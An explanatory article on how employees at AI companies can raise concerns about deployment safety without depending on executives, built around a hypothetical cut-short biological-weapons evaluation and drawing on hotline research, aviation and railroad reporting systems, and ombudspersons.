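# Channels for raising AI deployment safety concerns that do not depend on executives' favor

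## Where a safety concern can be stopped, and what independence requires

Companies that build AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Employees run most of these tests and are usually the first to notice when one falls short. A deployment safety concern is an employee's belief that releasing or using a model, inside or outside the company, poses a serious risk that nobody has properly handled. A channel is a defined route by which such a concern reaches someone who can act on it.

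Employees ordinarily raise safety concerns with their manager, and then with the executives above their manager. This often works, but the outcome depends on how one executive takes the news. Industries with a longer record of accidents, such as nuclear power and aviation, have therefore created other channels: anonymous reporting, ombudspersons (neutral people outside the management line who hear concerns in confidence), formal dissent procedures, direct lines to the board and whistleblower laws. AI companies and legislators have begun to adopt some of these.

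### The ten-day release case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company finds, ten days before a release, that her colleagues cut short a test of how much the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The plan called for 200 tasks, then two weeks in which specialists would try to draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. The team ran 70 tasks and dropped the specialists' phase. The summary for the launch meeting reports no significant danger, which is true of the 70 tasks. Five people know about the change. The executive in charge has promised customers the date and wants to launch. As far as the evaluator can tell, nobody has broken a law, but the company promised the full test in its published safety policy.

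She may be wrong. Another team may have examined the same issue with a better test, and the executive may know this when she does not. Somebody competent has to find out whether she is right before the ten days are over.

The time pressure has precedents. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test its models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reported that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but if the second is right, a one-week test could easily have missed those capabilities.

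### The five decision points

A safety concern can be stopped, or the person who raised it can suffer for doing so, at five steps: receipt, assessment, investigation, the deployment decision, and the treatment of that person.

A concern can first be stopped by the person who receives it. The evaluator writes to her manager, who reports to the executive. A hostile executive can tell the manager to keep the matter off the launch agenda, while an impatient one only has to reply that he will read her note properly after the launch. *Call on AI Companies*, from AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, describes two failures familiar from other industries. Some reports go straight to the managers involved, who intimidate the sender, and others go to human resources staff who do not know what to do with them.

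The evaluator could also hide her name, either by reporting anonymously, so that the recipient does not know who she is, or by reporting confidentially, so that the recipient knows but promises not to reveal it. Anonymity depends on the technology and on how many people could have written the report (here, five). Confidentiality depends on whether the recipient keeps that promise, and on whether an executive can force the recipient to break it. She must also choose between an internal channel, which ends with someone in the company or on its board, and an external one, which ends with a regulator or another outside body. Most people seem to start inside. AIWI cites figures from the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to settle the matter internally, though these figures exclude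 people whose reports earned no award.

At assessment, someone decides whether the concern deserves more work. A hostile executive can give this job to the person who shortened the test. He can also point to a reporting policy that covers only breaches of law, when many AI risks involve no such breach. An impatient executive may demand a yes or no by that evening on whether the concern is a reason to stop the launch, and an honest evaluator without the missing results can only say that she does not know.

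An investigation needs the test logs, the model, computing time and people who understand the test, and the executive may control all of these. He can reserve the computing time for the launch, or limit the inquiry to whether the team followed procedure and leave out whether the model is dangerous. Outside evaluators, organizations that test models for a company without belonging to it, could investigate, but the company arranges their access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's support since GPT-4 for independent evaluations of early model versions, in which outside teams apply their own methods. Even a team with excellent methods can do little for the evaluator who raised the concern if the executive decides whether and when it sees the model.

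Suppose the investigator confirms the gap. If the executive alone decides whether to deploy, he can read an accurate report and launch anyway. That may be the right decision, since companies appoint executives to weigh risks, and a fair hearing does not entitle the evaluator to win. But he is judging a concern that threatens his own deadline. The board of directors is above him, and it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. But boards meet only at intervals and learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise. The board's authority helps the evaluator only if the report reaches directors in time and they are willing to act on it.

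An evaluator risks retaliation as soon as anyone learns her name, and the risk can last for years. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, lost pay or equity, or any other harm done to a person for raising a concern. One AI company insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarizes a study of 281 restaurants in which managers were more likely to rate employees as poor performers if they challenged existing policies, and viewed those who defended the policies more favorably. Weaker employees may complain more, which a comparison of ratings cannot rule out. Managers may also mark down critics without noticing, and an impatient executive could do the same.

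AI companies pay partly in equity, and employees who leave lose whatever has not yet vested. If the evaluator holds a $2 million grant that vests monthly over four years and is dismissed after 14 months, she loses about $1.4 million. A confidentiality agreement also forbids her to disclose company information, such as the test tasks. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, could stop her from saying publicly that its testing is poor, even if she reveals no secrets. AI companies have faced disputes over both dismissals and such agreements.

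### Who controls each point

These possibilities suggest testing any channel by asking who controls each decision point and whether an executive can change that at will. "At will" means alone, before the release, and without having to justify it to anyone. Written procedures tend to fail on the second question. If an executive can reassign a safety officer at will, the executive controls the deployment decision, even if the officer has the right to delay any launch.

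| Decision point | Who controls it in the ten-day case | What would put it beyond the executive's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The evaluator's manager, who reports to the executive | A recipient outside his reporting line, and a dated record he cannot delete |
| Assessment | Someone the executive picks | Written criteria that include risks which break no law, and an assessor he did not choose |
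| Investigation | The executive, through staff, computing time and access | A standing right to the logs, the model and the computing time |
| Deployment decision | The executive | Someone else with power to delay, whom he cannot remove alone |
| Treatment of the person | Her manager and the executive | Outside review of any adverse step against her, for a fixed period |

A determined board can rewrite any arrangement, so none is fully independent of leadership. How independent an arrangement is depends on how many people must agree to change it, how long the change takes, and who would notice.

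The first four points come one after another, so a concern has to survive all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a four-in-five chance at each point and that the chances are independent. It then gets through 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 41 percent. A perfect reporting line, which makes receipt certain, raises this only to 51 percent. If the person who makes the deployment decision will launch regardless of the report, the figure is zero, however good the other steps are. If one executive controls all four points, the chances are not independent. Whether the concern gets through then depends on whether that executive is receptive or hostile, which is the dependence a separate channel is supposed to remove.

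### What keeps employees silent

The fifth point can take effect before the others, because an employee who expects bad treatment may never send the report. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) draws on 89 interviews at a high-technology multinational, in two manufacturing units and two research and development units whose scores differed significantly on a company survey about speaking up. When employees explained why raising issues seemed risky or futile, they pointed to leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as to their immediate bosses.

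According to Psych Safety's summary of *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, employees' sense that speaking up was futile outweighed their fear of it by about 1.8 to 1 with immediate supervisors, because they thought their supervisors were unable to act. Fear weighed more with higher leaders, and employees who expected speaking up to them to be futile blamed the leaders' lack of interest. Much of the fear came from automatic deference to rank and had little to do with anything a particular leader had done. The leaders who mattered most were those with power over a unit's main uncertainties, who were plant directors in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research. Before an AI release, that leader is plausibly whoever controls the launch date, although this extends the finding well beyond the company where the interviews took place.

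One finding is that hotlines, ombudspersons and open-door policies may make employees feel less safe, because having them implies that speaking up is dangerous. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?", which is a good question and close to the test above.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at the beliefs behind such reluctance. They ran four studies: interviews in a large corporation, a survey to see whether the same beliefs turned up more widely, and two further studies that developed and tested a questionnaire. They identified five beliefs that people hold without examining them:

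- People who created or run a process will take offense at suggestions to change it.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- Exposing the boss in front of the boss's own superiors is disloyal.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up damages a career.

These beliefs helped to explain silence even after the researchers allowed for personality, attitudes and working conditions. They need not feel like fear. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, speaking up seems risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson writes that the research drew on interviews with more than 230 employees, who held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. The second and third beliefs are the troublesome ones for the evaluator, because she has only a gap in the data and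 using a channel to the board would mean exposing her boss to his superiors.

Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal. On seven-point scales, each extra point of a team manager's openness was associated with 0.75 points less silence from resignation and 0.49 points less from fear. Each extra point for the organization's general climate was associated with 0.19 and 0.12 points less, and the 0.12 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Members of a team also tended to share the beliefs that keep employees silent. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, had found the opposite in four organizations, where these beliefs did not cluster in teams and depended little on the workplace. If Glassenberg is closer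 to the truth, replacing a bad executive will not soon get silent employees talking. The evidence for a general link between leadership and silence is stronger. Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Silence Golden?*, pooled 168 samples covering 63,134 employees and found that silence was related to various leader-related factors.

Most of this evidence consists of people describing their own silence. An employee who distrusts her manager may rate him as unreceptive and herself as silent on the same form, and researchers cannot tell from a single survey which came first. Interviews in one company, in units picked for their contrast, do not show how common silence is elsewhere or whether a different channel would have changed a decision.

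Recordings avoid some of these problems. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that crew members had voiced a concern about a hazard in all but two. The researchers scored each response −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for spoken agreement or 2 for immediate action. The average was 0.89. Before the crash of Kalitta 808, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew concentrated on finding a strobe light. The sample contains only accidents, so it excludes flights that a warning saved, and a crew in danger has a motive to speak that an evaluator at a desk lacks. The transcripts still show that people can raise a concern, and even win agreement, without anyone acting in time. A channel that only encourages reports does not solve that problem.

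### What companies have reason to protect

Executives want control of these points partly for security reasons. The evaluator's evidence includes tasks about biological weapons, the model's answers to them, and perhaps details of where its safeguards fail. If this material is copied carelessly, it could help an attacker or a competitor. Whoever receives the concern must be able to handle the material safely, which limits the possible recipients, and those who remain tend to be people the executive appointed.

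The colleague who stopped the test may have had a sound reason, and he needs to know the allegation to answer it. Some reports will be mistaken, and others will use safety to continue a quarrel about strategy or promotion. A delay costs the company money even if the concern is unfounded.

Good leaders can also make formal channels rarely needed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, paused access, and added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited use. Although this is the company's own account, and pausing internal use breaks no promise to customers about a launch date, it is an example of an AI company stopping when something went wrong.

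Raising a concern with a receptive executive is probably faster than any formal procedure and less frightening than calling a hotline, but that executive may leave a month before an important release. If the company waits until a hostile successor takes over to set up a channel, it will need that successor's consent.

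## Anonymous and confidential reporting

An employee who fears retaliation may still report a concern if nobody can trace it to her. Most large companies offer a hotline, usually a phone number and a web page, where staff can report misconduct anonymously. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 effectively requires listed companies to accept anonymous reports about accounting and auditing. An EU directive requires organizations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to the anti-corruption center U4. California now requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for safety concerns, and some AI companies run their own hotlines. Companies mostly built these systems to deal with fraud and harassment, so they are not well suited to concerns about deployment safety.

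### From report to closed case

Suppose the evaluator in the ten-day release case opens her company's hotline web page on the first day. The page carries the company's logo but belongs to an outside vendor. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of a sample of large US companies and found that vendors ran more than 90 percent of the telephone lines, and that two vendors, NAVEX and Convercent, ran more than 90 percent of the web pages. Besides describing the concern, people using the web forms often had to state where and when the problem occurred, how large it was, how often it had happened and who knew about it.

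When an employee submits a report through a vendor's form, the system gives her a case number and a password. The vendor passes her report to the company without her name. Company staff can post questions on the case, and she can log in to read and answer them, so the two sides can correspond for weeks while she stays anonymous. If she loses the password or never logs in again, the correspondence ends. Four companies in the sample instead used answering machines or similar services, which left them no way to ask questions of a caller who wanted to stay anonymous.

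The vendor's part usually ends there. Someone at the company sorts the report by subject and sends it to the legal department, internal audit, human resources or another office. That office decides whether to investigate, and an investigator collects documents and interviews people. The company then closes the case as substantiated, partly substantiated, unsubstantiated or lacking enough information to decide. The evaluator may learn that the case is closed, but companies seldom tell reporters what action they took, because they keep disciplinary matters private.

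A company first has to decide how to take reports. Soltes had planned to make his test reports by phone as well as online, but dropped the phone reports because what reached the company depended so much on the operator who wrote it down. An operator who mostly hears about bullying and expense claims would probably misreport a concern about an unfinished biological-weapons evaluation. A web form preserves the evaluator's own words, but it may also let her attach dangerous test material, which shouldn't be stored in a vendor's database. The form should let her identify the relevant logs without uploading them.

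Opinions differ on whether a vendor should take the reports. Soltes cites earlier research which concluded that companies do better to keep intake in-house, but also a whistleblowers' lawyer who approvingly described using a vendor as "like calling in a car insurance claim". A vendor has one clear advantage for the evaluator because it holds a dated copy of her report that the executive cannot quietly delete, although the company is still the vendor's customer.

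Sorting reports by subject also causes problems. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, divides reports into 24 types. According to its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), "Product Quality and Safety", the type closest to a deployment safety concern, made up 0.69 percent of the reports its customers received in 2025. The people who read hotline reports therefore rarely see such concerns. They can misjudge even a familiar subject. When two companies received an inquiry about held-back invoices, they told the sender to talk to human resources. An AI company can add a category for model safety and send those reports to someone who understands testing.

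The investigator can also reveal the evaluator's identity. If he asks for the logs of one particular test two days after the report arrives, the team will guess why. If he asks for the logs of every test behind the release, or if the company already audits some tests at random before each launch, the request reveals much less. Both approaches take more staff time, which is scarce in the last week before a release.

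Closing a case takes longer than the evaluator has. Among NAVEX customers, the median time was 28 days in 2025, up from 21 the year before, and 36 days for product quality and safety cases. Even reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property took a median of 16 days. Companies presumably take some action before closing a case, but one that handled the evaluator's report at the usual speed would finish weeks after the launch. Companies need a separate rule for urgent cases, such as giving the recipient one day to tell whoever decides on the launch that a serious concern is still open.

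A very quick closure can be misleading too. NAVEX found that companies closed 15 to 25 percent of cases on the day they arrived, depending on the category. It cautions that many of these had only moved to another department, which was still investigating them out of view of the hotline's supervisors.

### Who receives the report, and what happens if it names them

The most important setting in a reporting system is the list of people who can read a new report. If the company's general counsel receives all reports, she will read a report accusing her first and decide who investigates it. The usual remedy is a conflict rule. The form has a field for the people involved, and if one of them is on the recipient list, the system hides the report from that person and sends it to a substitute, such as a director or an outside law firm.

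A rule that keeps reports away from the people they name fails when the reporter leaves somebody out. The evaluator might name the colleague who stopped the test but omit the executive, because she has no proof that he asked the colleague to stop it. The report could then go to the executive's deputy, or to a lawyer who has already approved the launch summary. Pari Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* lists several ways investigations go wrong after a report has arrived safely. In one, a member of the board's audit committee forwards the matter to the general counsel without realizing that the counsel has a conflict of interest. In another, a powerful chief executive or finance chief orders the compliance officer to end the investigation. In a third, the head of human resources hears about the case in a meeting and carelessly breaks confidentiality.

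Excluding people by role is safer. Under such a rule, nobody responsible for a release, or working under someone who is, may read reports about its safety. A small AI company may then have no one inside who is both independent and technically competent. It could instead pair an outside recipient with a technical adviser from an unrelated team. The system should also send each report to two people at once and record who opens it, so that one recipient cannot suppress it without the other noticing. Neither measure helps if an executive can edit the recipient list the week before a launch.

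### How an anonymous reporter becomes identifiable

The most basic way to lose anonymity is through technical traces. When Soltes called one company's hotline, an employee told him he had the wrong number. She then used caller ID to call him back, said he had called the right number, and offered to take his anonymous report. Another company accepted anonymous e-mails only from company accounts, which identified the sender.

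Even without such absurdities, the evaluator's company may hold many traces that could identify her. Its network may record that her laptop visited the vendor's page. A document or screenshot may carry its creator's name in the file properties. If she reopened the test logs an hour before filing the report, the access records will show it. She can avoid much of this by using her own device and connection and attaching nothing, but the company has to publish the hotline's address where people can reach it from outside. Soltes could not test 19 companies because they kept the hotline details behind a login or a similar barrier, and a login can record who looked for them.

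Writing style is harder to hide. The company stores years of the evaluator's test reports and chat messages, and a manager who has read them may recognize a favorite phrase. Software can also compare habits such as punctuation, sentence length and the frequency of common words. Finding one author among six, with ample samples from each, is far easier than among thousands. She could ask a language model to rewrite her report in neutral prose, but the company's own system may record both her draft and her name.

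Often nobody needs any of this to guess who wrote a report, because so few people knew the facts. Suppose five people knew about the shortened test and one of them has since told a friend in another department, so six people could have written the report. An executive who picks one of the six at random has a one in six chance of being right, or about 17 percent.

The executive will usually have clues about who wrote the report. The evaluator, for example, may well have objected in a meeting before she turned to the hotline. If he believes that someone who has objected is five times as likely to file a report as someone who has not, he gives her a weight of five and the other five people a weight of one each. The chance that she wrote it is then 5/(5 + 5), or 50 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength, such as a familiar turn of phrase, raises her weight to 25 and the chance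 to 25/30, or 83 percent.

| People who could have written the report | No clue | One fivefold clue | Two fivefold clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 20 | 5% | 21% | 57% |
| 60 | 2% | 8% | 30% |

The fivefold figure is invented, but the table shows how much depends on the number of people who know. A company can raise that number by letting everyone who works on a release see how many tasks were planned for each test and how many were completed. Then 60 people may be able to spot the gap instead of six. This need not conflict with security, because the counts are harmless even when the tasks are dangerous.

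An executive can also ask the six people whether they wrote the report. Five can truthfully say no, but the evaluator who wrote it must lie or refuse to answer. A company that is serious about anonymity therefore has to forbid and punish attempts to identify reporters. This rule also protects people who did not write the report, because an executive who acts on a suspicion he is 50 percent sure of will punish the wrong person half the time.

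The friend in the other department could file the report instead. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) describes an analysis of two million employee reports from 2004 to 2017, in which companies were nearly twice as likely to substantiate secondhand reports as firsthand ones. The researchers think managers see secondhand reporters as helpful and assume they checked the story first. Part of the difference is probably because firsthand reports include more minor complaints about the reporter's own working conditions. If the friend files the report, the evaluator can honestly deny writing it, although the executive may still wonder who told the friend.

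### Detail makes a report useful and traceable

The evaluator could write that "a safety test for the next release was inadequate". Hundreds of employees might have written that, but an investigator would not know where to start. The evaluator could instead write that the biological-weapons evaluation departed from its plan, which narrows both the investigator's search and the list of people who might have sent the report. Or she could write that the team ran 70 of 200 tasks and dropped the specialists' phase. An investigator could check this in an hour, but only six people could have sent it.

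An anonymous evaluator can soften the trade-off by releasing the detail in stages. She starts with a vaguer version, sees who replies and how, and adds facts if the recipient seems trustworthy. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, found that reports with few details were particularly useful to companies in avoiding litigation and fines. Compliance officers told them this was because some employees use a thin first report to find out whether anyone will talk to them, and then tell everything in person. But 71.5 percent of the reporters in those data gave their names, which makes a personal conversation easy. An anonymous evaluator can communicate only through the case number, and each answer she gives narrows the list of suspects further.

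She can also choose details that more people could have noticed. For example, she could ask that someone "compare the planned and completed task counts for every test in the launch summary." That comparison would reveal the gap, and anyone with access to both documents could have asked for it, even without having heard about the change. This approach works best when the problem leaves a written record, and poorly for a claim about motives, such as that the executive ordered the cut to protect his launch date.

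The same distinction matters for the colleague who stopped the test, since he cannot question an anonymous accuser or learn whether the person holds a grudge. He does not need to if the allegation is that 130 tasks are missing, because the logs will show whether that is true and he can explain his reasons. But an investigator has little evidence with which to test an anonymous accusation of bad faith, and should be slow to believe it.

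When only six people could have raised a concern, a confidential report may serve the evaluator better than an anonymous one. The executive could probably have guessed her identity anyway, and giving her name to the recipient lets her explain the technical problem fully and answer questions quickly. The recipient can also confirm that she raised the concern and when. An employee who stays anonymous may later struggle to show that the company punished her for a report, since the company can say it never knew she sent one. An evaluator who reports confidentially still depends on the recipient to keep her name from the executive.

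### The record of company hotlines

*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study already mentioned, is the best direct test of hotlines. Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, drew a random sample of 250 companies from the S&P 500 and the S&P index of medium-sized companies. He sent nearly all of them four inquiries over two months, in random order. The inquiries concerned a city council member who wanted to use the company's parking lot for his child's school, an instruction to hold back invoices, a co-worker photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who favored staff willing to drink with a client. Soltes wrote them as requests for guidance so that he could observe part of what companies do with a report, which outsiders normally never see.

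One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting. The 12 kinds he recorded included disconnected telephone lines, e-mails that bounced and web links that led to the wrong page. He suspects that many of these lines once worked and then stopped working because nobody checked them. Such faults are easy to find, since anyone can call the number.

Once a report got through, about 90 percent of companies responded within two weeks. This was better than skeptics had predicted, but the evaluator's model would already be on sale by then. The answers were also inconsistent. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer to the parking lot request without asking for more information, and Soltes reports that 52 percent of them approved it and 47 percent refused. The companies' characteristics explained little of this variation. Companies were more likely to treat the invoices as a serious matter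 in replies signed by a named person (18 percent) than in other replies (4 percent). People may take more care over an answer that carries their name, or companies that sign their replies may be more careful in general.

In the working paper, 13 percent of the companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, typically by urging employees to identify themselves. Companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years did this more often. The estimated likelihood was 10 percent for a company with one violation and 17 percent for a company with three. The companies may still have had good reasons, because named reports are quicker to investigate and people who must give their names are less likely to invent things.

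A prompt reply does not prove that a company investigated the report. Soltes could not see what happened inside the companies, and he deliberately sent no further information when they asked for it. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security systems company, who found that nobody had properly investigated a scheme despite more than seven hotline calls about it over two years. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000. At the bank Wells Fargo, officers did not follow up on numerous hotline reports that employees were creating fraudulent customer accounts.

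*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) offers evidence on whether hotlines prevent harm, using nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, obtained from NAVEX. Companies that received more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and smaller amounts to pay. In an earlier version of the study, which Stubben and Welch summarized in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's use of its system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less in settlements over the following three years.

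Their explanation is that reports bring problems to managers early enough to fix them. The result counts against the common assumption that a company with many reports must have many problems, but it does not establish that adding a hotline reduces lawsuits. They also found that companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less, so well-run companies may receive more complaints and face fewer lawsuits for reasons unrelated to the hotline. Most of the reports also had nothing to do with technical danger. Human resources matters accounted for 54.9 percent and workplace safety for 8.1 percent.

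NAVEX's latest benchmark is larger, covering 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organizations in 2025. NAVEX has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines work, and all the organizations are its customers. As Morrison (2026), in *Benchmarking*, notes, it counted only those that had received ten or more reports, which leaves out the hotlines that hardly anyone uses. At the median organization:

- employees and others sent 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record;
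- 55 percent of reports were anonymous;
- the company substantiated 44 percent of the allegations it decided, or 50 percent of named ones and 34 percent of anonymous ones;
- 31 percent of anonymous reporters returned to the system at least once after filing.

The anonymous share looks inconsistent with the older data, in which 71.5 percent of reporters gave their names. Much of the difference probably arises because a median gives a small organization the same weight as a large one, and the largest organizations tend to have a lower share of anonymous reports. Safecall (2026), another vendor, reports that 56 percent of its own cases were anonymous.

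Some of the gap between 50 and 34 percent must come from the subject of the reports rather than anonymity itself, because people withhold their names most often in the disputes that are hardest to prove. Among the 2025 reports, 40 percent of those about discrimination were anonymous, and companies substantiated 32 percent of discrimination allegations. For product quality and safety, only 18 percent of reports were anonymous, and companies substantiated 69 percent of allegations. An evaluator with a checkable claim about missing test tasks probably has better odds of having it substantiated than the average anonymous reporter. However, the substantiation rates exclude cases that companies closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports may well end that way more often.

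The outcomes suggest that a standard hotline may be poorly suited to deployment decisions. When companies substantiated a report, they disciplined somebody in about a third of cases and changed a policy in 7.1 percent. Hotline staff are used to looking for someone at fault, but the evaluator mainly wants somebody to run the other 130 tasks before the launch, not to discipline her colleague. Companies substantiated only 16 percent of retaliation complaints. Either many such complaints are mistaken or retaliation is very hard to prove, and an employee deciding whether to trust a hotline cannot tell which.

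### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

People in aviation can report safety problems without going through their employer. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, set up a reporting program and asked the space agency NASA to run it. The FAA expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, may send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives on the order of 100,000 a year.

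The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude, for example, fills in a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details. NASA staff first check for crimes and accidents, which the system excludes. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names attached. The rest go to analysts, who according to NASA are active and retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics.

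An analyst can use the strip to contact the pilot if something is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy, so she has the only proof that she filed the report. NASA also deletes anything in the report that might identify her or anyone else. The report is therefore confidential while analysts can still ask questions, and anonymous afterwards. If it contains time-critical information, NASA promptly passes the de-identified version to the FAA and others who need it. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached confidentiality in running the system.

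The strip matters because of what the FAA offers in return. It may not use the reports in enforcement, apart from those about crimes and accidents. If it learns of the altitude violation in some other way, such as from radar, it can still find the pilot in violation, but it will impose no fine and will not suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
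- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

This immunity is deliberately limited to honest mistakes and does not protect a pilot who broke a rule on purpose. The ten-day limit gives pilots a reason to report while they still remember what happened and before they know whether the FAA has noticed.

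### Close calls on the railroads

US railroads have adapted this model in their Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which began as a pilot in 2007. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) describes it as voluntary, non-punitive and confidential. A close call is an unsafe event or condition that could have caused an accident, such as a train passing a stop signal on an empty line. A third party, now NASA, takes the report, interviews the employee if necessary and removes identifying details. The report then goes to a peer review team at the railroad, which includes representatives of labor, management and the regulator. The team looks for causes and recommends corrective action to the railroad's managers.

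The peer review team is the main difference from the aviation system, where NASA sends out alerts and publishes findings but no group at the airline has to work on the reports. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers 12 years at four pilot sites, at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, and combines safety records with interviews and surveys of the workforce.

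Safety culture improved at all four sites. Derailments fell at three of them, disciplinary hearings at two and injuries at one. At one site, derailments from human error fell by 41 percent. At another, derailments fell by 30 percent and injuries by 18 percent in periods when employees used the system heavily. Reilly (2017), presenting results for the regulator, reported that disciplinary hearings fell by 39 percent, which saved $890,000.

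These results are encouraging but rest on few cases. The railroads took part voluntarily, and the regulator paid for the evaluation, which one of its employees co-wrote. Other changes over the 12 years could also have reduced derailments. The link with periods of heavy use is somewhat stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but a site that is paying attention to safety may both report more and have fewer derailments. Vantuono reports in *FRA C3RS Strengths, Weaknesses Identified* that a federal research center evaluated the program again between 2022 and 2024 and recommended improvements.

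### Why these systems fit patterns of error better than one decision

A report about an altitude deviation is almost as useful after NASA removes the names, because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. If 40 of them misread the same chart, the chart needs correcting. The evaluator's concern, however, is about one model at one company. If a neutral body removed the company, the model and the test, it could report only that somebody had cut an evaluation short. If it kept those details, the executive would recognize the case at once and could narrow the source to six people. Very few companies build the most capable models, so a lightly disguised warning might still be easy to trace.

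The protection would not suit the evaluator either. Pilots mostly need protection from the regulator, because they are reporting their own errors, and the FAA can promise not to fine them. The evaluator has broken no rule and fears her employer, so a regulator's promise to waive its own penalties would not help her unless the company also agreed not to discipline employees who report, as railroads do when they join C3RS. Her colleague stopped the test deliberately, so the aviation immunity would not cover him.

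Neither system has authority over operational decisions. NASA can pass on a time-critical warning but cannot ground an aircraft, and a peer review team recommends changes to managers, who may decline them. The evaluator has only ten days before the launch, which is as long as a pilot gets just to file a report. In that time, somebody must receive, assess and investigate the evaluator's report and then persuade the person in charge of the launch.

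A neutral body could still help AI companies with recurring problems. Evaluators at several companies might report tests that ran out of time, monitoring that failed, or summaries that didn't mention missing results. After a year or two, the reports might show that companies tend to drop the specialists' phase in the last two weeks before a launch, and the companies or a regulator could set a minimum time for it. That would protect later releases, but the model an evaluator had originally reported on would have been in use for more than a year.

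## Ombudspersons and employee concerns programs

An evaluator with ten days left before a launch needs someone close enough to the launch to act on her concern but outside the executive's control. Some organizations have an office for this purpose, either an ombudsperson or an employee concerns program, which is a team that investigates safety concerns separately from line management. People often confuse the two, and an evaluator who goes to the wrong one can lose days.

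### What each office does

Ombudspersons have a professional body, the International Ombuds Association, whose standards rest on four principles. Its *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) lists these as independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Impartiality means that the ombudsperson sides with neither the evaluator nor the executive. Informality means that the ombudsperson takes no part in formal investigations or decisions.

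Suppose the evaluator visits an ombudsperson on the first day. He asks her what she knows and what she wants to happen. He explains which channels the company has, and may help her describe the gap in the test without accusing her colleague of bad faith. With her permission, he might ask the executive whether people at the launch meeting know how many tasks the team ran. He would not name her, but the executive could still guess, since only six people knew. If several evaluators have told him about shortened tests, he can warn the company's leaders of a pattern. He does not collect the test logs or rule on whether 70 tasks were enough, because that would require him to take a side.

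The staff of an employee concerns program would record an evaluator's concern, judge how urgent it is and assign an investigator from outside the team. The investigator would read the logs, interview people and write up the findings. The program would then tell the evaluator the result and check whether anyone has fixed the problem. *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (The Day, 2021) quotes Dominion Energy's chief nuclear officer as saying that every nuclear plant has such a program outside the normal management chain. Employees at his plant could also go directly to the regulator, and they had a separate system for reporting faults in equipment and procedures.

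The ombudsperson suits an evaluator who is frightened or unsure whether she has a case. If she mainly wants someone to investigate the missing 130 tasks, she needs the concerns program. One person cannot do both jobs well, because an investigator has to keep records and reach conclusions, and an ombudsperson promises not to do either.

### Why telling an ombudsperson may not notify the company

Legal duties and penalties often depend on what a company knew. A company has legal "notice" of a problem when someone has formally told it, or told a person whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under the older *Standards of Practice* of the International Ombudsman Association, as the body was then called, "communications made to the ombudsman are not notice to the organization". Ombudspersons may only refer people to an office that can accept notice. They keep no records on the organization's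 behalf that identify visitors, and they follow a standard practice for destroying their notes.

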